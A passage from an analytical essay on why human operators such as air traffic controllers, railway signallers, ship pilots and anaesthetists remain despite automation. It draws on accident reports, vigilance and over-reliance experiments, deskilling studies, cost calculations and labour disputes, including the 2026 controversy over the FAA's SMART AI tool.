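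During the ground stop, controllers still had to land about 3,500 aircraft that were already in the air, using equipment that kept cutting out, as Hurt reported in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the trouble began in Arkansas, where a contractor was replacing copper wires with fibre, and blamed either a 20-year-old router or the installation. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash. The official investigation was still under way.

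Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, told Hurt that "when the equipment fails, the air traffic controllers never do". The union wants some of the modernisation money to go to controllers. The 3,500 aircraft did land, but his claim is false as a general rule. The controller at Überlingen was working with degraded equipment and noticed the conflict too late.

Software in the controllers' place would have lost the same radar data and radios. A person can improvise around that, for instance by asking one crew to relay a message to another. The controllers also had help from the procedures airline crews follow when they lose radio contact, from TCAS, which gives a last protection against collision, and from the ground stop, which kept new traffic out. Before the failure, controllers may also have already given instructions that would keep aircraft apart without further contact. Software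 could work to that standard too, though the test program Hawk did not in August 2025.

### Signallers and the telephone

At many private level crossings in Britain, a farmer who wants to cross the line telephones the signaller to ask whether there is time. The interlocking does not check the answer. Suppose the panel shows a train somewhere in a section that begins six miles from the crossing and ends four miles from it. At 90 mph, the train could take from 2 minutes 40 seconds to 4 minutes to arrive. If the farmer needs three minutes to move some cattle across, the signaller should refuse, but one who assumes the train has only just entered the section might say yes.

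*Class investigation into human performance in signalling operations* (2020), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), examined the decisions signallers make to protect level crossing users and people working on the track. The chief inspector, Simon French, called a good decision by the signaller "often the last line of defence against tragedy". He also explained why these decisions were becoming harder. Signallers now supervise larger areas, so more people telephone them during each shift. Because trains are faster, more crossing users can no longer rely on looking down the line. Managers have rightly cut back on track work between moving trains, so signallers have to block the line more often. RAIB found that signallers did not always have the support they needed.

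One recommendation was that Network Rail involve signallers when it changes their equipment or procedures. Stewart (2022) reported that the company had revised its forms so that its ergonomists could check that signallers were involved, and the regulator marked the recommendation as implemented. This is evidence that the process improved, but it does not yet show that decisions did.

These telephone calls involve everyday decisions rather than rare events. Nobody has automated those decisions, although equipment that shows a crossing user a red or green light already exists. The obstacle is probably the cost of fitting it at many little-used crossings. The inquiry is good evidence that people's safety depends on signallers, but weak evidence that it depends on their ability to handle the unforeseen.

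### The Baltimore bridge

The container ship Dali left Baltimore in the early hours of 26 March 2024 with local pilots aboard. A badly fitted wire in a switchboard came loose and cut the power, and the ship lost its steering and engine. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the official US accident report, the bow then began to swing towards a pier of the bridge. The crew restored power, lost it again and restored it a second time. Fortune (2024) reports that the crew started to drop an anchor and a pilot ordered a last turn of the rudder, which had little effect without the engine. About four minutes after the first blackout, the ship hit the pier and the bridge collapsed.

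The NTSB concluded that the attempts to change the ship's path were ineffective because it was already too close to the bridge. About a minute after the power failed, a pilot told a dispatcher ashore to get the bridge closed. Police officers, who happened to be at both ends because of roadworks, stopped the traffic, and it had cleared the bridge 48 seconds before the impact. Nobody warned the seven road workers and an inspector on the bridge, and six of them died. The Baltimore Banner (2025) estimated that they might have had 89 seconds to escape.

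The pilots' ship-handling skill, for which ports employ them, made no difference, but a call for help saved an unknown number of lives. A machine could have made that call. The NTSB recommends warning systems to stop motorists from driving onto a threatened bridge where no police are on hand. The ship's own automation might also have helped. The crew had set some circuit breakers to manual, and the first blackout lasted 58 seconds. The automatic setting would have ended it in 10. It would not have prevented either blackout, but it would have given the crew more time.

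The accident also suggests a risk for remote pilotage. In DanPilot's trial, the remote pilot depends on course, speed and position data from the ship's voyage data recorder. The Dali's recorder did not log such data while the power was out. A pilot ashore with the same feed might have lost this data when it was most needed, unless the link had its own power supply.

### NASA's count of interventions

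Single cases cannot settle whether operators do more good than harm. NASA researchers have tried to compare the total good and harm for airline pilots, whose work produces far more data than that of ship pilots or signallers. They start from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, which a panel of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots published in 2013. Trained observers had sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights worldwide and recorded an aircraft malfunction as a "threat" on 20 per cent of them.

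ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the US pilots' union, gives the resulting estimate. Between 2007 and 2016, airlines completed about 629,000 jet flights for every accident. A fifth of those, about 126,000, would have had a malfunction. If human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, then:

629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

Pilots therefore intervened about 157,000 times for every accident that human error contributed to. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) makes the same comparison and argues that designers who study only errors will remove abilities they have never measured.

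The estimate depends heavily on what "intervened" means. The working group defined a threat as something that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce safety margins, which could include quite minor faults. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) restated the figure as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which sounds more serious. Neither phrase means that an accident would otherwise have followed, and nobody knows how many of the malfunctions would have ended in one without the crew. If one in 10,000 would have, pilots prevented about 16 accidents for each one to which human error contributed. If one in a million would have, human error contributed to about six accidents for each one that pilots prevented. The two totals are equal at one in 157,000.

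The count leaves out some of what pilots do, such as avoiding bad weather. It also compares having a crew with having nothing in its place, when the realistic alternative is software that could work through many of the same checklists. The best evidence for keeping pilots therefore comes from failures that had no checklist. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group gives the example of a Malaysian Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005. Its software passed data from a faulty sensor to the autopilot and flight computer, and the aircraft's documents did not tell the crew how to respond. Malfunctions featured in over half of the 20 major incidents the group reviewed, which it took as successful rescues, but in only 15 per cent of the 26 accidents. The numbers are small, though, and the review also found errors in manual flying in over 60 per cent of the accidents.

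Holbrook and colleagues also interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe an unexpected event and how they handled it. The answers were useful for listing what pilots do, such as preparing an alternative plan early or slowing down to gain time. The researchers did not ask how often such events occurred, and they warned against judging an action by its outcome, since outcomes don't always reflect the quality of a decision.

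### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case against relying on an operator for rescues comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers regard operators as unreliable and automate what they can. They leave people the tasks that they could not work out how to automate.
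2. What remains is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires practised control skills, a working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state. People get all three by controlling the process, so those who only watch lose them or never acquire them.
4. A person usually has to take over when something is already wrong, so the task then needs more skill than normal operation does.
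5. People cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms can do the watching, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail.
6. Where a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone already in control can do. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

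The point about checking is too strong for some jobs. A controller can see that a clearance would send two aircraft to the same height without repeating the computer's search for the best route. The point holds better for deciding the order of late trains, where the effects of a decision may take an hour to appear. The claims about attention and skill need to be tested by experiment.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, applies her argument to the safety profession. It argues that specialists treat variation in how people work as a liability, although their own procedures and automation would rarely succeed without it. That may well be true, but an employer cannot learn from it how often the variation helps.

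### Experiments on attention and over-reliance

The half-hour limit goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. For two hours, participants watched a pointer jump once a second around a blank dial, and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times each half-hour. They caught about 85 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and still caught nearly three quarters in each of the later ones.

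Real failures are much rarer than 24 an hour, and rarity makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport screeners search bags. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

Over-reliance is a separate problem, in which people stop checking a machine because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with 24 people who flew a simple simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when it kept changing. In a follow-up where watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures. Operators usually have other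 things to do, so the first experiment is probably closer to working life.

Even experienced operators can rely too much on a machine. In a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, trained controllers were better at spotting a conflict without an aid than when a usually reliable aid missed it. People may also rely on a machine too little. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

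Advice from AI has similar effects. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
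| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures suggest that a radiologist is a poor safeguard against the system's errors. Even the very experienced group, which had only five members, was wrong more than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong. The figures don't measure whether radiologists do better with AI overall, and a system that is nearly always right could still be worth having.

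### What happens to unused skills

Airline pilots are a good group in which to look for skill loss. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit by the US transport department's inspector general, cites an FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90 per cent of flight time. Almost every group that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying skills, but few had direct evidence, since airlines do not usually collect it.

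In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan instruments and control the aircraft, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This supports Bainbridge's argument about the loss of knowledge more than her argument about the loss of manual skill.

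Skills can apparently begin to decline within months. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began to use AI that highlights suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but did not assign them at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

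### A failure every six years

Suppose an automated system needs someone to intervene once in 10,000 hours. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year will meet such a failure about every six years:

10,000 ÷ 1,600 = 6.25 years

If failures arrive at random, about 85 per cent of working years pass without one, and the operator can expect about five in a 30-year career. That is an average of one every six years. Few people would trust themselves to do something difficult under pressure and without warning if they had last done it six years ago.

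An event that each operator rarely meets can be routine for the employer. If each of the roughly 1,200 British signallers on duty at any moment met such an event once every 10,000 hours on duty, the railway would have about three a day. Managers who see three successful interventions a day may reasonably believe that their staff are well practised, although each of those signallers may be intervening for the first time in years.

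Suppose engineers make the machine ten times more reliable. The table starts with a person who catches 99 of every 100 failures, as in the calculation for the human backstop.

| Machine fails | Person catches | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 10,000 hours | 99% | Once per 1,000,000 hours |
| Once per 100,000 hours | 99% | Once per 10,000,000 hours |
| Once per 100,000 hours | 50% | Once per 200,000 hours |

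If lack of practice cuts the catch rate to 50 per cent, the better machine produces five times as many uncaught failures as the old one. The catch rate would have to stay above 90 per cent for the change to improve safety. But if an operator caught only 90 per cent of the old machine's failures, the system would be no worse off even if they caught none of the new one's. Whether deskilling cancels the benefit of automation therefore depends on how good the operators were to begin with, which hardly anyone has measured.

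Anaesthetists face even rarer emergencies but are better prepared for them. A British audit, NAP4, found a major airway complication in about one in 22,000 general anaesthetics, so an anaesthetist who gives 500 a year would meet one every 44 years on average. But anaesthetists manage airways by hand every working day, including many that are mildly difficult, so the emergency requires them to extend a skill they use regularly. A signaller who has to authorise a train past a red signal also stays in practice if equipment fails often enough, but a controller who had spent five years watching software separate aircraft would not have that practice.

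### Do the remedies work?

Simulator training is the usual remedy, and airline pilots repeat it at least once a year. It works best for failures that trainees expect. In 2013 Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure, sometimes in the form familiar from training and sometimes as a surprise. The pilots handled the familiar versions well but responded more slowly and much less consistently to the surprises. Some trainers told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that pilots knew the standard exercises so well that the exercises might not measure underlying skill.

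Varying the exercises seems to help. In 2018 Landman and colleagues trained ten pilots on predictable exercises and ten on unpredictable ones, and the second group coped better with a surprise test. Bainbridge had also recommended teaching general strategies, because no one can simulate an unknown fault.

Regular manual work is the most direct way to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take control for a short period in every shift. Balfe's signaller who switched off the route-setting software on quiet weekends did something similar, perhaps without meaning to. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and they then noticed more of the automation's failures. But the railway or airline gives up some of the efficiency it bought the automation for, and accepts ordinary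 human errors in exchange for better performance in an emergency.

Rotating operators protects their attention. The performance of Mackworth's participants did not decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. But short turns conflict with operators' need for an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. If a control room changed its staff every half-hour, the operators would be alert but would have only just worked out what was happening.

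Employers could also plant artificial computer failures to keep people attentive, though Bainbridge advised against this because operators would stop trusting the computer. None of these experiments followed operators long enough to test whether a remedy preserves their ability to handle an event that happens once every six years.

### Does better AI leave fewer rare events?

Better software can handle some situations that used to need a person, probably including most of the late trains that Britain's Automatic Route Setting handled badly. Current AI systems can also work out responses to situations that nobody programmed, which older automation could not do. But their failures are harder to predict. Engineers can list the cases that a rule-based program covers. With a learned system, neither the engineers nor the operator may know beforehand which unfamiliar situation it will get wrong,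 so the operator has less idea of when to step in.

A more capable decision-maker can do little about broken equipment. A loose wire blacked out the Dali, and a fault during network work left the controllers without radios. An AI controller would need the same radar data and communications as a human one. New equipment also fails in new ways. People interviewed by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group worried that failures not covered by any checklist might be becoming more common, even as flying became safer than ever. Better AI therefore probably means fewer rare events, with a larger share of them unfamiliar.

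Automation could also concentrate rare emergencies on one person. Suppose software runs ten air traffic sectors with 12 aircraft in each, and one controller supervises them all. A fault that disables the software everywhere leaves that controller with 120 aircraft, too many for one person to manage with any amount of training. Either the employer keeps nearly as many controllers as before, or the system needs a fallback that works without them.

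### How much rare events explain

If operators kept their jobs because of rare events, incident records should show that their rescues outweigh the errors they introduce. The records include rescues, but nobody has counted the errors and averted accidents well enough to compare them fairly. Employers could still keep operators because they believe the rescues outweigh the errors, even if that belief is wrong. Regulators seem to share it, judging by their rules. IMO's code for autonomous ships requires operators who are always ready to take over, and the FDA required an anaesthesia professional close at hand for Sedasys.

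The explanation is most convincing where the process has no safe state and help could not arrive in time. An anaesthetist has minutes to reopen an airway, and an air traffic controller called in from home would take too long to understand the traffic. In both jobs, rare events are a good reason to keep someone present and practised, which partly explains how many people are employed as well as why they keep their authority. Ship pilots are a weaker case, because ports need their local knowledge on ordinary days and the Dali's pilots could not stop the ship from hitting Baltimore's Key Bridge.

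Most of the signalling work that people call exceptional happens every day somewhere on the network. Signallers spend their shifts dealing with telephone calls from crossings, failed track circuits and late trains, while a truly rare event would require their help only once every few years. If these everyday problems disappeared, a railway could stop its trains when a rare event occurred and wait for a much smaller team to arrive.

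## Labour politics and the money saved by removing operators

Even where a smaller team would be safe enough, an employer has to overcome the staff's objections, and the change has to save more than it costs. Operators in all four jobs have had real influence over their pay and working conditions, but there is little evidence that this influence stopped machines from replacing them. The best test is the US air traffic control programme, which failed even though the government broke the controllers' union just as the programme was starting. Analysts working on it had also concluded that it would not save the FAA any money.

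### How operators influence automation

Strikes are the most visible way for operators to resist being replaced. Airlines and railways cannot store journeys to sell later, so even a one-day stoppage permanently loses them revenue. Licensing is less visible and longer lasting, because an employer cannot give a task to a machine, or to a cheaper worker, if the law reserves it for licence holders. Staffing rules set how many people must be present. Professions with seats on standards bodies help to write such rules, and any group can lobby legislators.

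US air traffic controllers cannot legally strike, so their union relies mostly on rules and lobbying. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to adopt staffing targets that agency and union staff had developed together.

British signallers can strike, and between June and September 1994 they repeatedly did so for a day or two at a time. Their union, the RMT, wanted a pay rise of about 11 per cent for past productivity gains, some of which came from new technology. Railtrack, which then owned the infrastructure, ran a limited service with managers and signallers who kept working, and the two sides settled on a new pay structure. The number of signallers had by then fallen by about a third since 1980, but the union asked for a share of the savings and did not try to reverse the cuts.

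American anaesthetists have fought mainly over which profession may work unsupervised. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, required a doctor to supervise nurse anaesthetists. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration published a rule that dropped the requirement. The American Society of Anesthesiologists campaigned against the rule, and in November the Bush administration replaced it with one that requires supervision unless a state's governor opts out. More than 20 states have opted out. In 2010 the economists Dulisse and Cromwell found no increase in deaths or complications in the states that had done so by then, though the nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the study.

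Ship pilots often have a legal monopoly and some control over who joins the profession. In Louisiana, serving river pilots chose the apprentices and, with few exceptions, picked relatives and friends. Experienced mariners sued after the pilots shut them out, but the US Supreme Court upheld the system five to four in *Kotch v. Board of River Port Pilot Commissioners* (1947).

The signallers' dispute was over pay, and the anaesthetists' and pilots' disputes were over who could do the work. Automation was at most a minor issue in them. Rules about who may do the work can still obstruct automation unintentionally. Britain, for example, grants pilotage exemptions only to deck officers.

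### The 1981 controllers' strike

On 3 August 1981 almost 13,000 US controllers went on strike. Their union, PATCO, wanted a $10,000 raise, a 32-hour week and better pensions (Pels, 1995, *The Pressures of PATCO*). President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. He then dismissed the 11,350 who had not, almost 70 per cent of the workforce, and banned the FAA from ever rehiring them. The government stripped PATCO of its right to represent controllers that October.

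This comes close to a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers change one factor. If union power had been the main obstacle to automation, the FAA should have made rapid progress once the union was gone. It had both money and a motive. In 1982 its head announced a modernisation programme costing $15 to $20 billion over 20 years. Pels argues that officials saw automation as a way to stop depending on skilled controllers, and quotes a trade magazine's remark that the FAA could replace the strikers with cheaper recruits "or with computers and black boxes". According to the magazine Airways, controllers had no recognised union until the National Air Traffic Controllers Association won certification in June 1987. Yet AERA 3, the phase that would have resolved conflicts between aircraft without a controller, never went into service.

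The FAA kept traffic moving by other means. About 10,000 controllers, supervisors and military staff, 7,000 fewer than before the strike, handled over 80 per cent of scheduled flights. They worked at least 48 hours a week instead of 40, which comes to about 71 per cent of the former hours:

(10,000 × 48) ÷ (17,000 × 40) = 0.71

Each hour of work therefore covered perhaps an eighth more traffic than before. Much of the gain probably came from spreading flights evenly through the day, which PATCO had asked for and the FAA had resisted. It did not last. The FAA lifted the limits on traffic but hired few replacements, and in many places the 48-hour week continued for years. By 1983 controllers were discussing a new union.

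The outcome shows that full automation could fail without a strong union to stop it. But this programme had serious faults of its own, so we can't infer from it what a strong union would have done to a well-run one. GAO, the audit office of Congress, traced those faults over several years. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1990) found that eight months into the work, the software for the new controller workstations was at least ten months late, mainly because of unsettled requirements and poor scheduling. Two years later, in another report titled *Air Traffic Control*, GAO said the estimated cost had doubled from $2.5 billion and completion had slipped by six years, because the FAA had underestimated the work. Neither summary mentions resistance from controllers.

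The timing also weakens the experiment. Research had begun by 1973, so the FAA did not invent the idea to punish PATCO. Controllers had a union again long before AERA 3 was due, and that union was seven years old when the government cancelled the programme in 1994.

That union did not want the cancellation. In April 1994 its director of safety and technology said controllers needed new equipment "yesterday", and both controllers and airlines supported finishing the project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Upgrade of Air Traffic Control System Stuck in Holding Pattern*. But controllers who wanted better screens would not necessarily have accepted software that took over their decisions. Nelson, who presented AERA 3 to teams of controllers, calls this a sensitive employment issue. He thinks his side had some success in persuading them that supervising the software would be a better job,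 though the controllers might remember those meetings differently.

The plan also had critics whose jobs were not at stake. In a 1982 report that Pels quotes, the RAND Corporation warned that the better AERA worked, the less its supervisors would question it. RAND proposed giving controllers a growing set of automated tools while keeping them involved minute by minute. Pels attributes the FAA's lack of interest in this proposal to a wish to limit workers' autonomy. That is possible, but engineers who had been working towards full automation since the early 1970s had their own reasons to prefer it.

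### Who would have gained

The FAA had promised Congress that modernisation would reduce costs to the taxpayer. Nelson worked on the benefit-cost analysis of the Advanced Automation System, the computer platform that AERA needed, and says the team found no net saving to the agency. His account is a memoir, written thirty years after a cancellation that he says outraged several of his colleagues. It also contains slips, such as treating the Congressional Budget Office as an earlier name for GAO, when the two have always been separate bodies.

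Nelson gives two main reasons. New equipment would have cost more to maintain, because it would have replaced each controller's single main screen with three larger ones that had their own processors. Merging approach facilities into large centres might have reduced staff, but controllers were paid more at facilities that handled more traffic. For example, if 100 controllers earned $100,000 each and a merger left 85 of them earning $120,000 at a busier centre, the wage bill would rise from $10 million to $10.2 million.

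The benefits would have gone to airlines and passengers, since AERA was meant to let aircraft fly closer to their best routes and heights. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1988), an audit of the same benefit-cost study, allows a partial check:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost | 3.8 |
| Value of passengers' time saved | 4.2 |
| All other benefits | 3.1 |
| Net benefit | 3.5 |

Time saved by passengers was the largest benefit, and without it the programme would have cost more than it returned. The remaining benefits included fuel savings for airlines as well as savings for the FAA, so on these figures the agency could not have recovered its costs. This supports Nelson, but the study used the government's required discount rate of 10 per cent a year. At the 3.5 per cent that GAO preferred, later benefits would have counted for much more, and the programme might have covered its cost even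 without counting passengers' time.

GAO was sceptical of the $4.2 billion estimate for passengers' time savings. The FAA valued passengers' time at $25 an hour, so if a flight with 300 people aboard arrived five minutes early, it counted as saving 25 hours, worth $625. Savings of less than 15 minutes made up 71 per cent of the total, and GAO doubted that such small savings should be valued this way. It also found that the survey behind the estimates had covered only business hours and had left out several kinds of long, efficient flights, which exaggerated the waste that a new system could remove. GAO still supported buying the system.

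Most of the expected benefit came from the automation itself. In testimony to Congress, *Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Automation System Investment*, White (1988) estimated that simply replacing the old equipment would bring a net benefit of $140 million, against $3.5 billion for the full plan with AERA. The savings explanation therefore needs amending for controllers, because automation promised large savings, but mostly to people outside the agency that had to pay for it. A tax on airline tickets supplied much of the money, so passengers were arguably paying for their own benefit, but Congress controlled the spending and, in Nelson's view, judged the programme by its effect on the budget.

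### A break-even calculation

Suppose the only benefit that counts is the operators' pay. Automation breaks even when

(R − B) × w = (C + A) ÷ Y + M

Here R is the number of posts removed, B the number of people the employer must keep as backup, and w the yearly cost of a post. C is the capital cost, A the cost of assurance (producing evidence that the system is safe), Y the system's life in years, and M any extra yearly upkeep.

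The calculation for US controllers uses a programme as expensive as the Advanced Automation System, whose 1988 estimate of $5 billion is roughly $14 billion in today's money. Controllers' median pay of $148,080 comes to about $200,000 if benefits add 35 per cent. The calculation also uses a system life of 20 years and, generously, no rise in upkeep. Nobody has published a figure for assurance, so the table uses an assumed figure of a fifth of the capital cost.

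| Costs included | Posts to remove | Share of 24,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3,500 | 15% |
| Capital and assurance | 4,200 | 18% |
| The same, keeping one backup for every two posts removed | 8,400 | 35% |

Fewer than half of the country's controllers work in en route centres, the only facilities AERA would have automated. Cutting 8,400 posts would remove most of the en route workforce. Interest at 3.5 per cent would raise even the first figure to about 4,900.

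The calculation is unfair to the programme because it includes money the FAA had to spend anyway to replace its old computers. If that was half of the capital, all three figures in the table fall by roughly half. The cost of moving staff makes little difference, since White put it at $52 million, about 1 per cent of the total. That estimate left out double staffing for up to three months while each new centre opened, and training replacements for the 15 per cent of controllers who might have resigned or retired rather than move.

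Cheaper software changes the result much more. The FAA's AI planning tool, SMART, comes under a 12-year contract worth $875 million, or about $73 million a year, which is the cost of about 365 controllers. SMART does not do a controller's job, but if software that did cost about the same and ran on existing equipment, it would pay for itself by replacing fewer than 2 per cent of controllers. The saving would then depend mostly on how many people were kept as backup. If covering for a software failure took nearly as many controllers as before, R − B would be close to zero and even free software would not pay.

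If controllers remain because replacing them saves little money, employers should automate first where each controller handles few flights. Remote towers fit this prediction. Since 2015, controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, have used cameras to direct traffic at Örnsköldsvik, a small airport. This saves the cost of a staffed tower and lets airports share controllers, but a controller still gives every clearance.

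The savings explanation fits railway signalling poorly. On Network Rail's 2011 figures, the full yearly saving from its new operating centres would repay their cost in less than five years. Despite this expected return, the company employs about as many signallers as it did in 2011. Either it overestimated how many jobs the centres could remove, or something other than the expected return held the project back.

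### Staff shortages and the 2026 dispute over AI

A shortage of operators makes automation easier to defend, because a machine that fills a vacancy puts nobody out of work. In 2025 the FAA was about 3,500 controllers short of its staffing target, according to AVweb's *What Happened?*, and many controllers worked compulsory overtime and six-day weeks. The size of the shortage depends on the target, which the union has helped to set.

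The shortage creates little financial pressure. Overtime had more than quadrupled since 2013, to about $200 million a year, but 3,500 more controllers at $200,000 each would cost $700 million. On these rough figures, the FAA spends less when short-staffed. Delays and tired controllers create stronger pressure, and travellers bear part of the burden.

A shortage also gives opponents of automation an argument, because they can present new software as an excuse for not hiring. When the FAA introduced SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for its suspension. He said he had learned that nobody had consulted controllers on the design or trained them to use it, and called it "unacceptable to use AI as a substitute" for rebuilding the controller workforce (Office of Representative Don Beyer, 2026,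 *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*). The FAA answered that staff review every recommendation (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). A talk with the head of the FAA eased some of Beyer's worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

A week later Beyer nevertheless joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking the FAA to pause the tool. Their letter of 9 October, which the Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, is mostly about safety. They asked how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, whether the FAA skipped any safety reviews, and whether controllers can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it. They also warned that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated advice. One question was directly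 about labour, asking whether the FAA had met its bargaining obligations and given the unions notice.

Reuters' *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026) reported the request on 13 October. The FAA extended SMART nationwide on 10 November, as Ryan reported, before the planned 90-day evaluation had ended. The lawmakers Reuters named were all Democrats, and their party did not then control the House, so they could ask questions but not make the FAA stop. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and a tool that issued clearances itself would probably meet wider opposition.

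Controllers do not always agree with their union either. In September, Giaritelli reported that more than 400 self-identified controllers had criticised both the FAA and the union (*Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*, 2026). They chose to come forward, so their number does not show how common the view is.

### Does labour power block automation?

The clearest case of controllers helping to delay a system came after AERA. In 1997 controllers who tried STARS, a new computer system for approach facilities, complained that windows on the screen could hide aircraft and that menus had replaced familiar knobs. The FAA had planned to buy the system almost off the shelf, but it agreed to redesign the controls, which raised the cost and contributed to a delay of several years. The complaints were reasonable and led to a better tool, and controllers never asked the FAA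 to abandon the system.

Opposition to closing workplaces may be more effective than opposition to machines. White cited a study predicting that towns would use whatever influence they had to keep their approach facilities, which employed 35 people on average. By 1994 the FAA had sharply scaled back its plan to merge them. Local politics may have contributed, but GAO had also shown that one alternative without mergers would cost over $750 million less and give up only about $200 million in benefits.

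Network Rail's hiring figures are evidence against the labour explanation for signallers. The RMT refused compulsory redundancies, but Network Rail hires about 500 signallers a year just to keep its numbers steady, so it could have cut 4,000 posts in around eight years by not replacing those who left. The union's condition would have slowed the cuts, but it cannot explain why the company is still hiring.

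Professional power has had more lasting effects in anaesthesia and piloting, where it works through rules about who may practise. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' standard, which would outlast any single dispute, requires qualified staff to stay in the room however good the machine is. But even in anaesthesia, the profession's influence is hard to separate from the medical need for someone who can open a blocked airway. The sedation machine Sedasys won approval despite strong opposition from anaesthesiologists, though on terms that kept one of them nearby.

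Labour power therefore seems mainly to change how automation happens. It affects pay, the design of the tools, how quickly jobs disappear and which profession supervises the machine. It sometimes delays a system by years, but none of these cases shows operators permanently blocking a machine that worked and that their employer could afford. They have rarely had to try, because nobody has yet offered an employer a machine that could do any of the four jobs in full.

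## Comparable jobs that did disappear

Machines have taken over other jobs in which a mistake could kill. New airliners have no flight engineer, passengers operate lifts themselves, and some metro trains run without drivers. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but a plan to leave one pilot alone in an airline cockpit has stalled. These cases help test explanations for why the four other jobs survived, because an obstacle that employers overcame elsewhere can't always be enough to keep an operator. The clearest difference is that in most of the jobs that disappeared, the process could stop safely or another person could take over when the machine couldn't handle a situation.

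### Flight engineers

A flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure. Pan American made the engineer part of the crew on its flying boats in 1935, when aircraft often needed repairs at remote stops. From 1948, US rules required an engineer on any airliner certified to weigh more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload and approved the DC-9 for two pilots, followed by the Boeing 737 in 1967.

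Unions defended the third crew position for much longer than the regulator did. In 1970 federal arbitrators kept a third crew member on United Airlines' 737s. A year later another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the same aircraft with two, citing its light traffic and fair weather. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike over the third seat in 1977 and accepted its removal in 1979. United flew its 737s with three people from 1968 until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The aircraft and the regulator were the same throughout, so this is unusually good evidence that a union can preserve a post for more than a decade after the technical need ends. *Aviation's Safeguard*, from the pilots' union ALPA, says Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, but the FAA had certified the aircraft for two.

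After ALPA objected to the FAA's approval of a larger DC-9 for two pilots, President Reagan asked three experts in March 1981 to settle the dispute. Their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) compared ten years of accidents on US passenger jets. It counted an accident as crew-related if investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

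| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two in the cockpit | Three in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Three-person crews did better in the bottom row, but departures are the better basis for comparison because most accidents happen near airports. The panel concluded that the two records were indistinguishable. With only 74 crew-related accidents, it could not have detected a modest difference in either direction.

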